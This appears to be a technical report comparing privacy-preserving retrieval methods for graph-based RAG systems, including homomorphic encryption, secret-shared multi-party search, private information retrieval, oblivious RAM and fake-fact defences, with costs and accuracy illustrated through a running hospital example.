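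A question over 500 records took 2,112.7 seconds, and one over 1,000 records took 4,361.2 seconds. If each additional record kept adding about 4.5 seconds, a question over 100,000 records would take about five days.

Decrypting the tokens and rebuilding the text took about half of the 1,051.8 seconds, while the encrypted threshold took only 139. Isozaki and colleagues compared an encrypted face with 222,049 stored groups of faces, also using an encrypted threshold, in 7 seconds on one GPU, but their system only had to report matches, not return text. Gao and colleagues used no GPU, so their system could be much faster, but hiding which records are selected still requires the host to process the full text of every record for every question.

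### Hiding only the question

RemoteRAG (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), designed for document collections hosted in the cloud, also leaves the records readable. This would suit a doctor who searches a medical library run by another company. The library isn't secret, but her questions might reveal what her patients have.

RemoteRAG avoids encrypted work on most of the collection by giving the host a rough idea of the question. The client adds noise to the question's embedding and sends it to the host, which finds the closest records. The client also sends the true embedding encrypted, and the host uses it to score only those records. The client decrypts the scores and requests the best few records. Because the host multiplies encrypted numbers only by readable ones, a simpler kind of encryption that supports only addition is enough, much like in the first half of the toy example.

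With a million documents, the host narrowed the search to a shortlist of 160 and the client retrieved 5. This took 0.67 seconds and 47 kilobytes of traffic. An unprotected search took 0.003 seconds and 8 kilobytes, while encrypted scoring of all million documents took 2.72 hours and 1.43 gigabytes. In every test, the shortlist contained all the documents that an exact search for the true question would have returned, so recall was 100%.

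Requesting five records by number can also reveal the question, because the average of their embeddings is close to the question's embedding. When the risk is too high, RemoteRAG has the host send all 160 records, each encrypted with a different key, and the client can decrypt only five. This technique, called oblivious transfer, raised the traffic to 108 kilobytes and added 0.01 seconds.

The speed depends on adding very little noise, and with so little noise the formal guarantee is almost meaningless. The guarantee is a form of metric differential privacy, which protects less as the distance between two questions grows. In the test, the noise moved the question's embedding by about 0.03, which corresponds to an ε of 25,600 for embeddings of 768 numbers. For two questions 0.1 apart, the guarantee allows the probability of what the host sees to differ by a factor of $e^{2560}$.

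Adding noise only partly protected the questions. Cheng and colleagues used software that reconstructs text from embeddings and scored how closely the result matched the original question, out of 100. The score was about 50 without noise, 30 at the noise setting they timed, and 10 with noise of 0.2. However, they consider the overhead at 0.2 unacceptable because the shortlist becomes too long.

Kurilenko also uses a shortlist, but the client builds it. The client downloads a compressed copy of the whole index, 97 megabytes for a million records, picks 100 candidates on its own machine and sends the host their record numbers with the encrypted question. A request took 288 milliseconds on average. The compressed copy reveals too much for a hospital to give it to every user, since embeddings rebuilt from it had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the originals.

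### Where the accuracy goes

Encryption barely reduces accuracy when the client does the ranking. Isozaki and colleagues searched a billion image embeddings by scoring 1,000 coarse groups, then about 18,000 finer ones, then about 75,000 records. At each stage the client decrypted the scores and told the host which groups to open. Recall at 10 was 90.45% with encryption and 90.6% with the same index unencrypted. An exact search would have had 100% recall, so the index caused 9.4 points of the loss and encryption about 0.15.

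An operator can recover some of the recall lost to the index by searching more groups. In unencrypted runs, searching twice as many coarse groups and four times as many fine ones raised recall to 97.4%, but the host would have to score more records.

Kurilenko found the same pattern on a million Wikipedia passages. The right passage was among the top ten for 92.75% of questions with an exhaustive search and 91.75% with the shortlist, whether or not the scores were encrypted. On six public collections with human relevance judgements, encrypted and unencrypted scoring of the same shortlist were equivalent within a narrow margin in five, and the sixth result was inconclusive.

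Shortening the embeddings makes encrypted search faster but can lower recall. On the 1.39 billion images, Isozaki and colleagues cut embeddings from 512 numbers to 256 or 128. Using the same index throughout, recall was 91.0% with unencrypted full-length embeddings, 90.0% with 256 numbers and 79.2% with 128. A question took 6.1 seconds with 256 numbers and 2.7 seconds with 128. The encrypted scores matched the unencrypted ones to within about 0.0001, so the drop in recall comes from the shorter embeddings.

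### Where the time goes

| System | Records | Hidden from the host | Unencrypted search | Encrypted search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RemoteRAG | 1,000,000 | the question, in part | 0.003 s | 0.67 s |
| GoldenRetriever | 100 | the question and the selection | 3.7 s | 1,051.8 s |
| Kurilenko | 1,000,000 | the question, except what the shortlist reveals | not reported | 0.29 s |
| PRAG-I | 100,000 | records and question | not reported | 1.29 s |
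| PRAG-II | 100,000 | records and question | not reported | 7.91 s |
| Isozaki and colleagues | 1,000,000,000 | records and question, if encrypted in advance | not reported | 2.3 s |

Encryption made search about 210 and 280 times slower in the two systems that have an unencrypted time for comparison. The slowdown matters less if the unencrypted search was very fast. Yao and colleagues found that an unprotected RAG system took about 8 seconds to answer, so an extra second or two of searching would be noticeable but tolerable.

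The fast times depend on scoring few records under encryption. In the billion-record test, the host scored fewer than 0.01%. The host also learns something from which groups the client opens, because it can see the access pattern even though it can't read the records.

These times omit part of a user's wait. The 2.3 seconds excludes network traffic and decryption on the client. It also excludes the time to encrypt the records, on the assumption that the operator has done this in advance. In the tests, the records were readable on the server, and the software encrypted the relevant ones for each question. With that step included, a question took 7.6 seconds. Kurilenko ran the client and the host on one computer, so the 0.29 seconds includes no network delay.

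### The user still gets a true answer

If a homomorphically encrypted search works, the user decrypts the same answer an unencrypted search would have given, so they can still rebuild a graph by asking about each entity that earlier answers mention. The survey *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats encrypted retrieval as protection for a system's input side and differential privacy as protection for its output side.

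Some encrypted systems reveal more to users than an ordinary system would, because they return exact scores. In the toy example, the question (1, 0) would return a score of 4 for Ana and the question (0, 1) a score of 3, which together make up her whole embedding. For embeddings of 672 numbers, Kurilenko notes that 672 suitable questions would be enough to recover a record's embedding, provided that the record is on the shortlist each time. The user could then try to reconstruct text from the embedding, as Cheng and colleagues did. Kurilenko lists limits on the number of questions and noise on the scores as possible defences, but the system has neither. Noise would be easy to apply under encryption, since it requires only addition, but in the ScoreShield experiments, noise strong enough for a meaningful guarantee ruined the search.

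Both PRAG and the system that Isozaki and colleagues built assume that one party owns the records, asks the questions and holds the secret key. If a hospital gave this key to every doctor and receptionist, each of them could decrypt any stored record they obtained, whatever their permissions. The hospital could instead keep the key on its own server, which would check permissions, encrypt each question and decrypt the results. That server would also have to detect attempts to extract the graph, because the host can no longer read the questions.

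## How does search split between several servers work, and what does it cost?

Secure multi-party computation (MPC), like homomorphic encryption, lets a hospital rent servers that can't read its records. The hospital splits every record into pieces and gives each server one piece, which is meaningless on its own. The servers compute on their pieces with ordinary arithmetic, which is much faster than arithmetic on ciphertexts. But they have to exchange many messages, and they can read the records if they pool their pieces.

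### Splitting a record into shares

In the earlier example, Ana's embedding was (4, 3), the question was (3, 4), and their inner product was 24. Suppose all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 101. To split Ana's embedding, the hospital's software draws two random numbers from 0 to 100, say 57 and 82, and sends them to server A. It sends 48 and 22 to server B, because 57 + 48 = 105 leaves a remainder of 4 and 82 + 22 = 104 leaves a remainder of 3. These pieces are called shares.

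If the question isn't secret, each server can compute an inner product on its own:

- Server A: 3 × 57 + 4 × 82 = 499, which leaves 95
- Server B: 3 × 48 + 4 × 22 = 232, which leaves 30

The doctor's software adds 95 and 30 to get 125, then divides by 101 and keeps the remainder, 24. Neither server can learn anything about Ana from its own share, however much computing power it has, because every possible embedding is equally consistent with that share.

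### When the question is secret too

The doctor can split her question in the same way, but then the servers have to multiply two numbers that neither of them holds. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers $r$ and $s$ and their product $t$, all split between the servers in advance. To multiply $x$ by $y$, the servers reveal $x - r$ and $y - s$ to each other. These differences look random, so they give nothing away. The product is then

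$$xy = t + (x-r)s + (y-s)r + (x-r)(y-s)$$

Each server can compute its share of the right-hand side without further messages. For Ana's 4 and the question's 3, with $r$ = 10 and $s$ = 20, the triple's product is 200, which is 99 modulo 101, and the revealed differences are 95 and 84. The formula gives 10,819, which is 12 modulo 101, the correct product of 4 and 3.

Each multiplication needs a new triple, and a search over a million embeddings of 768 numbers each needs 768 million multiplications. *Spruce* (Hua and Xiao, 2026) estimates from a smaller test that a direct search of this kind would take 9.4 minutes and send 88 gigabytes per question.

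### Why comparisons take many messages

The servers now hold shares of every score, but the shares 95 and 30 don't show either server whether Ana's score is higher than tamoxifen's. To compare two scores, the servers work through the scores' binary digits in steps, and many steps require them to exchange messages before continuing.

Finding the highest of eight scores takes three stages, as in a knockout tournament. With 100,000 scores it takes 17 stages, and finding the five highest one after another takes 85. One protocol that Hua and Xiao tested needed 531 rounds of messages for a single question. On a link between Singapore and Hong Kong, where a message takes about 17 milliseconds each way, the messages alone would take about 9 seconds.

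### Who could run the servers?

The protection depends on the servers not colluding. If the companies running A and B combined their shares, they could rebuild every record and every question, and the hospital might never find out. Most of these systems also assume that each server follows the protocol and at most tries to learn from what it sees.

Hua and Xiao suggest using two competing cloud providers, which would have little reason to cooperate. *P2RAG* (Ming, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Microsoft paper that gives other reasons to expect no collusion, such as legal barriers, conflicting business interests and the difficulty separate attackers would have in coordinating. *P2RAG* also cites two existing products that divide trust, though neither searches a collection of records. The messaging service Signal uses secure hardware from different manufacturers, and the cryptocurrency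 company Coinbase splits a wallet service between its own server and the customer's device.

An operator would have to check that the two servers are independent. In their network test, Ming and colleagues placed the servers in different countries, but both were in Google's cloud. That is fine for measuring delays, but in a real deployment the same setup would give one company control of both shares.

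Guarding against a server that breaks the protocol takes more computation. *Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers* (Tremblay Thibault, Killijian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that hides the question and lets the client check the server's work. The system took one to three minutes of server time per question on a collection the size of a clinical reference work.

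### From thousands of records to millions

Zyskind, South and Pentland (2023) say in *Don't forget private retrieval* that, to their knowledge, they were the first to apply MPC to retrieval for language models while hiding both the question and the records. Their system, PRAG, is unrelated to the homomorphic system of the same name.

Zyskind and colleagues used Shamir's secret sharing, which works with any number of servers. In its simplest form, the secret is the point where a line crosses the vertical axis, and each server gets another point on the line. If the secret is 4 and the line rises by 7 at each step, three servers get 11, 18 and 25. Any two servers can combine their points to draw the line and find 4, but one point alone fits every possible secret. The protocol requires fewer than half the servers to be corrupt, so an operator needs at least three servers to withstand one corrupt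 server.

In this scheme, the servers can add up all the products for a record before exchanging anything, so they send one number per record instead of one per multiplication. They then find the top records by repeated tournaments. To speed up the search, Zyskind and colleagues also built an index that groups similar records and lets the servers open the right groups without learning which ones they are. With this protection, the index returned over 99% of the results it returned without it. All the servers ran on one processor, so the reported times include no network delay.

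P²RAG, published by Ming and colleagues in March 2026, avoids the tournaments. The user's software guesses a score threshold, and the servers reply with the number of records that pass it. The software raises the threshold if too many pass and lowers it if too few do. Finding about 16 records among a million takes 16 guesses. The software sends each guess as a pair of keys, one per server, which let the servers test all the records at once without seeing the threshold. The records come back unsorted, which hardly matters because the language model will read all of them.

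This method gets faster as the user asks for more records, because it needs fewer guesses. To retrieve 1,024 of 131,072 records, P²RAG took 0.45 seconds of server time, while Zyskind and colleagues' system took 144 seconds. A search of a million records took 6.89 seconds, compared with 0.64 seconds without protection.

In September 2026, Hua and Xiao reduced the work per record. In their system, Spruce, a neural network gives each text a 128-bit code, and similar texts get codes that differ in few bits. The servers can find where two codes differ without exchanging messages, and counting the differences takes far fewer messages than multiplying embeddings. The servers select every record whose code is within a fixed distance of the question's code. The client then receives the full embeddings of those records and ranks the records itself.

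The table shows how the three systems did. Accuracy is measured against an unprotected search.

| System | Servers and trust | Records | Accuracy | Time per question | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zyskind and colleagues, exact search | any number, fewer than half corrupt | 100,000 | best match correct 97.5% of the time | up to 10 s | no figure in bytes |
| P²RAG | two, no collusion | 1,048,576 | recall of 100%, tested on 171,332 records | 6.9 s, plus 7.2 s on the Singapore–Hong Kong network | 352 MB |
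| Spruce | two, no collusion | 5,416,593 | recall at 10 of 67% | 3.0 s on a very fast link | 486 MB |

P²RAG's recall figure shows only that rounding the embeddings to whole numbers doesn't reduce recall. Its traffic figure may be too low. The published protocol has the servers exchange a masked value for each of the 1,024 numbers in every embedding, which would come to about 17 gigabytes for a million records. The traffic formula, however, doesn't depend on the embedding's length. The figure could be right if the servers exchanged the masked records once in advance and reused them.

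Spruce's recall looks poor, and on three other collections it was between 83% and 95%. But the final ranking kept 95% to 98% of its quality, judged by which documents were actually relevant, because other relevant records replaced the missing ones. Such replacements would help less with a question that only one of Ana's letters can answer.

Spruce's speed also depends on the connection between the servers. On the largest collection, a question took 3.0 seconds at 10 gigabits per second, 6.3 seconds at 1 gigabit and 39.9 seconds at 100 megabits. If the two servers also made their own triples, they could answer only 185 questions an hour at 1 gigabit per second, because they used up triples faster than they could make them. When a small hospital-run machine helped make the triples and the servers searched only about a fifth of the collection, the rate rose to 5,826 questions an hour.

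Spruce gives up some privacy for speed. Both servers see which stored records pass the distance test, typically several hundred to two thousand per question, but not their contents. Hua and Xiao tested whether a server could use this access pattern to guess which records resemble each other. After 20,000 questions, 10% to 28% of the guesses were right. P²RAG hides which records matched, but took 21.7 seconds on the same collection when Hua and Xiao timed it.

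### Fetching a record without revealing which one

Private information retrieval (PIR) is a narrower tool that hides only which record someone fetches. Suppose two servers hold the same four records, with values 5, 8, 2 and 7, and a doctor wants the third. Her software requests the sum of a random selection from server A, say the first, third and fourth records, and gets 14. It requests the sum of the same selection without the third record from server B and gets 12. The difference is 2, the record she wanted, but each server receives only a random selection.

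PIR can leave the records readable to the servers, so it suits a public medical library better than a hospital's files. Spruce uses PIR to fetch letters that the hospital has already encrypted, which hides both what the letters say and which ones are fetched. Other versions of PIR need only one server because they use encryption instead of a second copy of the records.

A doctor usually knows her question but not the number of the record that answers it, so the software has to turn the question into record numbers. *PILLAR* (Nguyen, Trieu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a word index. The client privately fetches the entries for words such as "tamoxifen", then ranks the resulting passages locally by their embeddings. Searching 8.8 million web passages took 0.098 seconds in the fastest setting, over a simulated long-distance connection.

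Hiding the question doesn't have to make retrieval worse. PILLAR was scored on how high it ranked the right passage, with 1 for first place, a half for second, and so on. At its slowest setting it averaged 0.318, compared with 0.266 for PACMANN, an earlier private system, and about 0.31 for an unprotected search using PACMANN's embeddings.

To prepare for searches in the kind of PIR that PILLAR uses, the server first sends the whole collection to the client, which a hospital could never do with patient records. *Amora* (2026) criticizes PACMANN because its preparation and search both send too much data for clients with slow connections. With more hardware, much larger collections can be searched. According to Kurilenko, Tiptoe, which combines PIR with homomorphic encryption, searched 360 million web pages on 45 servers in 2.7 seconds and sent about 60 megabytes.

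### Several organisations, one search

Secret sharing also lets organisations search their combined records without showing them to each other. Suppose Ana's oncologist works at a hospital and a separate clinic has a letter about her drug allergy. In Zyskind and colleagues' design, both organisations split their records among the same servers, and one search covers both sets.

In *Threshold-Protected Searchable Sharing* (Guo, 2025), the organisations themselves act as the servers. Each one has to store a share of every organisation's records, and any group of at least a chosen size can search together. If five hospitals set the threshold at three, an intruder in two of them learns nothing from the shares, but any three hospitals could rebuild everyone's records.

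Guo's design, published in July 2025, keeps the usual HNSW index of linked records. Its main claim is about how the work grows with the number of records, not about running time or recall. Guo calculates that sharing the index directly takes work proportional to the square of the number of records, and that a more compact form makes the work proportional to the number itself. But the square applies only if every record links to every other, and HNSW limits the links per record. With at most 32 links each, a million records have at most 32 million links, not the trillion that the square implies. The compact form probably still saves work, but much less than the claim suggests.

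Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Architecture for Cross-Institutional Collaborative RAG* that hospitals and banks would not collude, because they are bound by privacy law, care about their reputations, and would leave evidence that a partner could report. This is a reasonable argument about deliberate collusion, but it doesn't cover an intruder who breaks into several hospitals through the same software supplier.

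Some systems for joint search don't rely on secret sharing. In *Supercharging Federated Intelligence Retrieval* (2026), each organisation searches its own records, and a server merges the results on special hardware that shields its memory, so the organisations have to trust that hardware. *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026) describes a way for a buyer's software to score encrypted documents from two sellers before deciding which one to pay for. The sellers search their own collections, so they still see the question.

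Mao and colleagues say that institutions in such a group want general insights without exposing individual records to each other. A joint search that returns the clinic's letter about Ana to a user at the hospital exposes one of those records.

### Adding noise inside the protocol

Differential privacy limits what users can learn, so it could fill this gap. Its noise is easy to add because servers can add numbers to their shares without exchanging messages.

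Suppose three hospitals want to publish how many of their patients take tamoxifen, with a guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 for each patient's record. The Gaussian formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 4.9. If each hospital published its own noisy count, the total would have noise of about 8.5. With MPC, each hospital can instead add noise of about 2.8 to its share, and the published total has noise of about 4.9.

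However, each hospital knows the noise it added and can subtract it, which leaves only 4.0 to protect the other two. To make up for this, the hospitals can each add a little more noise, or use a protocol that generates the noise jointly so that none of them knows it. Joint noise generation is an established field, and *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (2026) cites earlier work that applied it to statistics, model training and synthetic data.

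Retrieval systems have mostly added noise to the question instead. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (2026) adds it to the question's embedding before encrypting it, and Zyskind and colleagues suggest something similar for a faster version of their system that reveals to the servers which groups of records are searched for a question. This noise helps hide the doctor's question from the servers, but it does not hide Ana's records from a user.

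Two searches of the preprint server arXiv on 6 December 2026 found no retrieval system that adds noise to protect the stored records inside an MPC protocol and measures the accuracy. Palanisamy and colleagues also observe in their survey that researchers usually study these protections separately.

The results for each protection suggest why they are hard to combine. Noise on the similarity scores ruined the search in the ScoreShield tests, and noisy voting needs about 50 copies of a language model. According to Mao and colleagues, the best MPC systems take several minutes to produce one token with an 8-billion-parameter model. At three minutes each, running 50 copies under MPC would take two and a half hours of computing per token.

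An operator could avoid this by adding the noise before splitting the records, for example by creating differentially private synthetic letters and secret-sharing those so that the servers couldn't read them. This is less attractive for several organisations, because each would have to create its synthetic letters alone. One hospital may have too few letters about a rare cancer for their common content to survive the noise, even if five hospitals together would have enough.

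## Can relations be followed under encryption, and who reads the result?

The encrypted searches measured so far compare a question with a list of embeddings. In graph RAG, this finds only the starting points, such as Ana and tamoxifen. The software must then follow relations from them, and a host that watches it do so can learn a lot without decrypting anything.

Li and colleagues report that PRAG resists graph reconstruction attacks, but the graph is its HNSW index, which only links similar embeddings. In such an attack, a host could rebuild the index from the records each search touches and learn which records resemble each other. PRAG's defence wouldn't stop a user from rebuilding a knowledge graph from the system's answers.

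### What the host learns from each step

Suppose the hospital encrypts each entity's list of relations separately and stores the lists on a rented server. A doctor asks which department is treating Ana. Her software requests Ana's list, decrypts it, finds Dr Lee, then requests Dr Lee's list and finds the oncology department. The host can't read either list, but it sees requests for record 17 and then record 52.

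This is the access pattern, which *ObliGraph* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2026) defines as the order, location and size of every read and write. Dr Lee's list, with four hundred patients and a department, is over 100 times as long as Ana's, so the host can tell that record 52 is a hub. The second request depends on the answer to the first, so the host can also infer that records 17 and 52 are linked. After enough questions, it can map the links. If it knows from elsewhere which doctor has about four hundred patients, it can identify record 52 as Dr Lee's and infer that anyone whose record leads there is probably a cancer patient.

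Designers of encrypted graph schemes use leakage functions to describe what the host can learn, one for building the store and one for searching it. *Structural Leakage in Graph Encryption* (2026) assumes a host that knows the graph, or even chose it, and tries to work out the questions.

The simplest way to hide which record a search needs is to read all of them every time. Oblivious RAM is a cheaper way. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *GORAM*, build on a version that works as follows:

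1. The servers shuffle the records into a secret random order.
2. To fetch a record, they compute its position and read it. The order is random, so the position doesn't reveal which record it is.
3. They keep a copy of the record in a small stash.
4. For each later request, they search the stash first. If the record is there, they read an unused position anyway, so a repeated request looks like a new one.
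5. When the stash is full, they shuffle everything again.

The stash usually holds the square root of the number of records, so with 10,000 records the servers reshuffle after 100 requests.

Oblivious RAM doesn't hide how many requests a question needs. *A Privacy-Preserving Graph Encryption Scheme Based on Oblivious RAM* (2024) describes a way to find the shortest path between two entities while hiding everything from the host except the path's size. In the doctor's case, the host would learn that the answer was two steps away.

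### The cost of padding

The operator can hide how long the lists are by padding each one with dummy entries to the length of the longest. The software also has to follow the dummies to hide how many lists the second step needs.

Suppose Ana has 3 links: to Dr Lee, who has 401 links, to tamoxifen, which has 1,000, and to Hillside School, which has 20. An unprotected search reads 3 entries in the first step and 1,421 in the second, for a total of 1,424. If every list is padded with dummies to 1,000 entries, the first step reads 1,000 entries, of which 997 are dummies. The second step follows all 1,000 and reads a million more. The total is 1,001,000 entries, about 700 times as many as in the unprotected search, and a third step would add a billion.

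| Approach | Entries read in step 1 | Total after step 2 | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No padding | 3 | 1,424 | none |
| Pad lists to 1,000, follow every entry | 1,000 | 1,001,000 | none |
| Pad lists to 1,000, follow the best 5 | 1,000 | 6,000 | loses routes through any other entry |
| Cut or pad lists to 54 | 54 | 2,970 | loses most of a hub's links |

The limit of 54 comes from FB15k-237, the public set of Freebase triples. *BlindStep* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,000 of its entities and found that 95% had at most 54 neighbours, while the best-connected had 1,433. In ogbl-biokg, a biomedical graph, the figures were 158 and 15,806, so a hub of 1,000 links is modest. If the operator cut Dr Lee's list to 54 entries at random, oncology would remain on it only about 13% of the time.

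Padding can also take more reads than scanning the whole graph. The medical graph that Liu, Zhang and Wang built for their extraction tests had 28,046 relations, so checking all of them in both steps would take 56,092 reads. *Survey and Open Problems in Privacy Preserving Knowledge Graph* (Chen, Cui and colleagues, 2020) outlines a search that scans the whole graph, which servers hold as secret shares. At each step, the servers compute a hidden 1 or 0 for every entity, relation and fact, and multiply by it so that only the matches remain. The next step starts from this hidden result. The paper leaves open how to compute the ones and zeros, which is the difficult part.

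### Which private graph searches exist?

*CryptGraph* (2014) used homomorphic encryption so that a cloud server could analyse a graph it couldn't read. *Knowledge Graphs* (2020), a survey, describes encrypting individual entities or relation names under different keys, so that each partner can read only some of them. Searching encrypted graphs tended to leak the access pattern, meaning which entries a search touches. According to Chen and colleagues, GraphSE², an earlier system for querying encrypted graphs, had this leak. A later design, in *Verifiable, Efficient and Confidentiality-Preserving Graph Search with Transparency* (2025), does part of the search in protected hardware but still leaks the access pattern for two of its tables.

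Xu and colleagues compared eleven earlier schemes that find a given pattern in a private graph. Six of them hide the access pattern, but each of the six either leaves the stored graph readable or needs several servers that don't collude.

GORAM answers one-step questions, such as who an entity's neighbours are, using secret shares on three servers. It assumes that an attacker controls at most one server. Fan and colleagues shuffle the entities, divide them into groups and pad the groups instead of each entity's list. Each group gets a random mix of hubs and ordinary entities, so the groups are similar in size and need less padding. On five kinds of artificial graph, the padded store was 1.03 to 5.11 times the size of the original.

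On a Twitter graph with 41.6 million accounts and 1.4 billion links, GORAM took between 58 milliseconds and 35.7 seconds to answer a question, depending on its type. Finding an account's neighbours required scanning about 71 million links, or 5% of the graph. On two much smaller graphs, every question took less than 136 milliseconds. The servers were on a very fast network, where a message and its reply took 0.12 milliseconds.

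GORAM returns an entity's neighbours to the user's software, which then has to send a new query for each neighbour to follow the second step. Ana's software would send four queries in total, which would take about half a second on one of the smaller graphs. But the servers would receive three follow-up queries, revealing that the first entity has three links. To hide this in a graph whose largest hub has 1,000 links, the software would have to send 1,000 follow-up queries every time, which would take over two minutes.

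BlindStep keeps the result of a step hidden, so that the next step can start from it. It is designed for two organisations, such as a hospital with a list of candidate entities and a clinic with facts about them. A separate protocol first matches the candidates to the facts. The two sides then add up a score for each candidate and keep the best five as secret shares. With 256 rows, including padding, this took 0.72 seconds on a local network. On a connection with a 100-millisecond round trip, the fastest of six versions took 1,028 seconds, or about 17 minutes, because it needed 20,723 rounds of messages. These times exclude the matching and the time the two sides spend preparing random numbers in advance.

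On the local network, 8,192 rows took 18.9 seconds, or about 2.3 milliseconds each. At that rate, the 1,001,000 entries in the padding example would take about 38 minutes. Following only the five best-scoring links would leave 6,000 entries, which would take 14 seconds. That makes it the realistic choice, but it works only if Dr Lee scores among the top five of Ana's links.

BlindStep also fixes how many facts can support one candidate. If any candidate has more, the step stops without a result and both sides learn that a limit was exceeded. With a limit of 10, about 90% of sampled steps on FB15k-237 would have stopped. Considering one relation at a time cut this to 17.8%, and raising the limit to 50 cut it to 1.1%. On the biomedical graph, 79.3% would still have stopped with one relation at a time and a limit of 100, so a question involving a common drug could often get no answer.

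ObliGraph, built by Xu and colleagues, searches for a whole pattern at once on a single server with protected hardware. Its fully hidden version tries every way of matching stored entities to the points of the pattern. For a pattern of three points in a graph of 12,283 entities, that is about 1.9 trillion combinations, so Xu and colleagues ran exact pattern matching only on graphs with fewer than 30 entities.

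A faster version drops candidate matches early when they can't succeed, and uses a form of differential privacy to limit how much the access pattern can depend on any one link or label. The noise adds extra work, which slows the search but doesn't make it less accurate. In the tests, though, the noise had up to a 5% chance of being negative, which could have ended a search early. For a looser kind of matching, the faster version handled a graph of 82,000 entities but couldn't finish one of 317,000 within 24 hours.

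None of these encrypted systems passes its results to a language model, so there are no measurements of how accurate the answers would be. An exact encrypted search would find the same facts as an ordinary one, and any loss of accuracy would come from the limits that make the search practical.

*FedV-KGQA* (2026) comes closer to answering whole questions, but it leaves the triples with their owners instead of searching a shared encrypted store. Each organisation holds different relations, so one might have prescriptions and another staff records. A chain from Ana to tamoxifen would then be within one organisation's data, but a chain from Ana to Dr Lee's department may need both. The method assumes that each question comes with its starting entity and that the graph doesn't change, which wouldn't hold in a hospital.

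### Making a stolen graph useless

Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue in *Making Theft Useless* that encryption is too slow for graph RAG because the software would have to decrypt much of the graph for every question. They cite earlier work for this rather than timing it themselves. Their claim is too pessimistic about finding the starting points, which PRAG can do in seconds, but it seems fair for following relations while hiding which parts of the graph are read.

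Their alternative, AURA, leaves the graph readable and adds false facts to it. The software first looks for the smallest set of entities that includes at least one end of every link. For the five facts about Ana, that set is Ana, Dr Lee and tamoxifen. For each of these, it generates false facts from plausible false relations and invented entities, and adds the one that changes a language model's answers most. Every entity and relation gets an encrypted tag marking it as true or false. The operator's software decrypts the tags and removes the false facts before passing the rest to the model. A thief without the key can't tell which facts are false. The encryption has to be randomised, as Wang and colleagues assume in their proof, or all the true facts would carry the same tag.

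They tested AURA with four language models on four sets of questions:

| Who runs the system | Result |
|---|---|
| Authorised user, with the key | same answer as the original graph on 100% of questions, 1% to 14% slower |
| Thief | 4% to 6% right, among questions the original graph answered correctly |
| Thief using Microsoft's GraphRAG | 7% to 8% right |
| Thief after trying to remove the false facts | 17.7% right |

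The last result came from a deliberately strong attempt at cleaning, using software trained on the original graph, which a real thief wouldn't have. The attempt still removed only 19.8% of the false facts.

AURA protects the operator's investment much better than it protects patients, because the stolen copy still contains every true fact. A thief might find both "Ana takes tamoxifen" and "Ana takes ibuprofen", but Ana's link to an oncologist would suggest that the first is true. AURA also doesn't stop authorised users from rebuilding the graph by asking questions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on keeping the system internal and monitoring its use.

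### Who reads the retrieved facts?

A language model has to read the retrieved facts to write an answer. So however well the search hides them from the host, the protection usually ends when the operator's software decrypts the results and sends them to the model provider.

The operator can run the language model on its own hardware. Mu and colleagues describe systems in which a cloud server searches encrypted records and a local machine decrypts the results and writes the answer. This suits homomorphic search, because the operator already needs a trusted server to hold the key and could run the model on it too. They note that the arrangement is more complex and needs more powerful local equipment. A smaller local model also reasons less well, which matters little for finding Dr Lee's department from two triples but could matter a lot if a doctor asks whether a patient's prescriptions are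 safe together.

An operator can replace each entity's name with a meaningless code before sending the facts to an outside model. The provider would receive "E17, treated by, E5" and "E5, works in, E9". The model would answer that E9 is treating E17, and the operator's software would put the names back. The codes don't affect this answer because it depends only on the links. But if the model sees "E42" instead of "tamoxifen", it can't use what it learned in training about the drug, such as which medicines interfere with it.

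Codes also make it harder to find the right facts, because a search can't match a question about cancer drugs to a code like E42. *Ctrl-G* (2026) mentions earlier methods that address this by combining codes with descriptions based on an entity's relations. For example, if people take E42 and it treats something, it must be a drug. The description makes the entity searchable but also reveals its type to the provider.

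Coding replaces the names, and RelGuard alters the relations instead, but both leave visible how the entities are linked. Someone may still recognise the person coded as E17 if the facts include a school, an oncologist and a date. *Knowledge Graphs* discusses stronger ways to anonymise graphs. Unlike codes, these blur the data so that individuals are harder to pick out, though the paper notes that two of them protect only against someone who knows a limited part of a person's surroundings. An operator who uses codes can draw new ones for each question, so that the provider can't easily combine everything it has seen about one person into a profile.

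Some systems call the model several times per question, for instance to choose which relation to follow next, and each call can expose a different part of the graph. *Ctrl-G* uses earlier searches to guide later ones, partly because similar questions would otherwise repeat the same failed searches and send more data to the model's provider.

**Protected hardware.** Some processors can run software in a trusted execution environment, an area whose memory the rest of the machine can't read. Software inside it can read the facts, but the company that owns the server can't. Xu and colleagues measured a slowdown of 0.6% to 2.5% on AMD processors, depending on the type of graph search. ObliGraph took 9.6 seconds for a similarity search that took an earlier system based on secret sharing about 400 seconds, but the two systems ran on different machines and gave different guarantees.

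These figures are for searching graphs on ordinary processors, so they don't show how much a language model would slow down. Large models usually run on graphics processors, for which Nvidia offers a similar protected mode. Moving encrypted data in and out of these processors adds delay.

Protected hardware alone doesn't hide the access pattern. This is a serious problem for graph search, where each read depends on the data, but less so for many language models, which use the same weights whatever the prompt says. The host could still see how long the prompt and the answer are, and models that send different inputs to different parts of the network would reveal more. Xu and colleagues also leave out attacks on the processor itself, such as cache timing, so the operator has to trust the chip's maker to have prevented them.

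**Encrypted inference.** In principle, servers could run the language model on encrypted or secret-shared facts, and only the user would read the answer. If MPC takes three minutes per token for a model with 8 billion parameters, generating the sentence "Ana is under the care of the oncology department, apparently for breast cancer", which is about 16 tokens, would take about 48 minutes. An operator could run a model of that size unencrypted on its own single graphics card and get the same answer in seconds.
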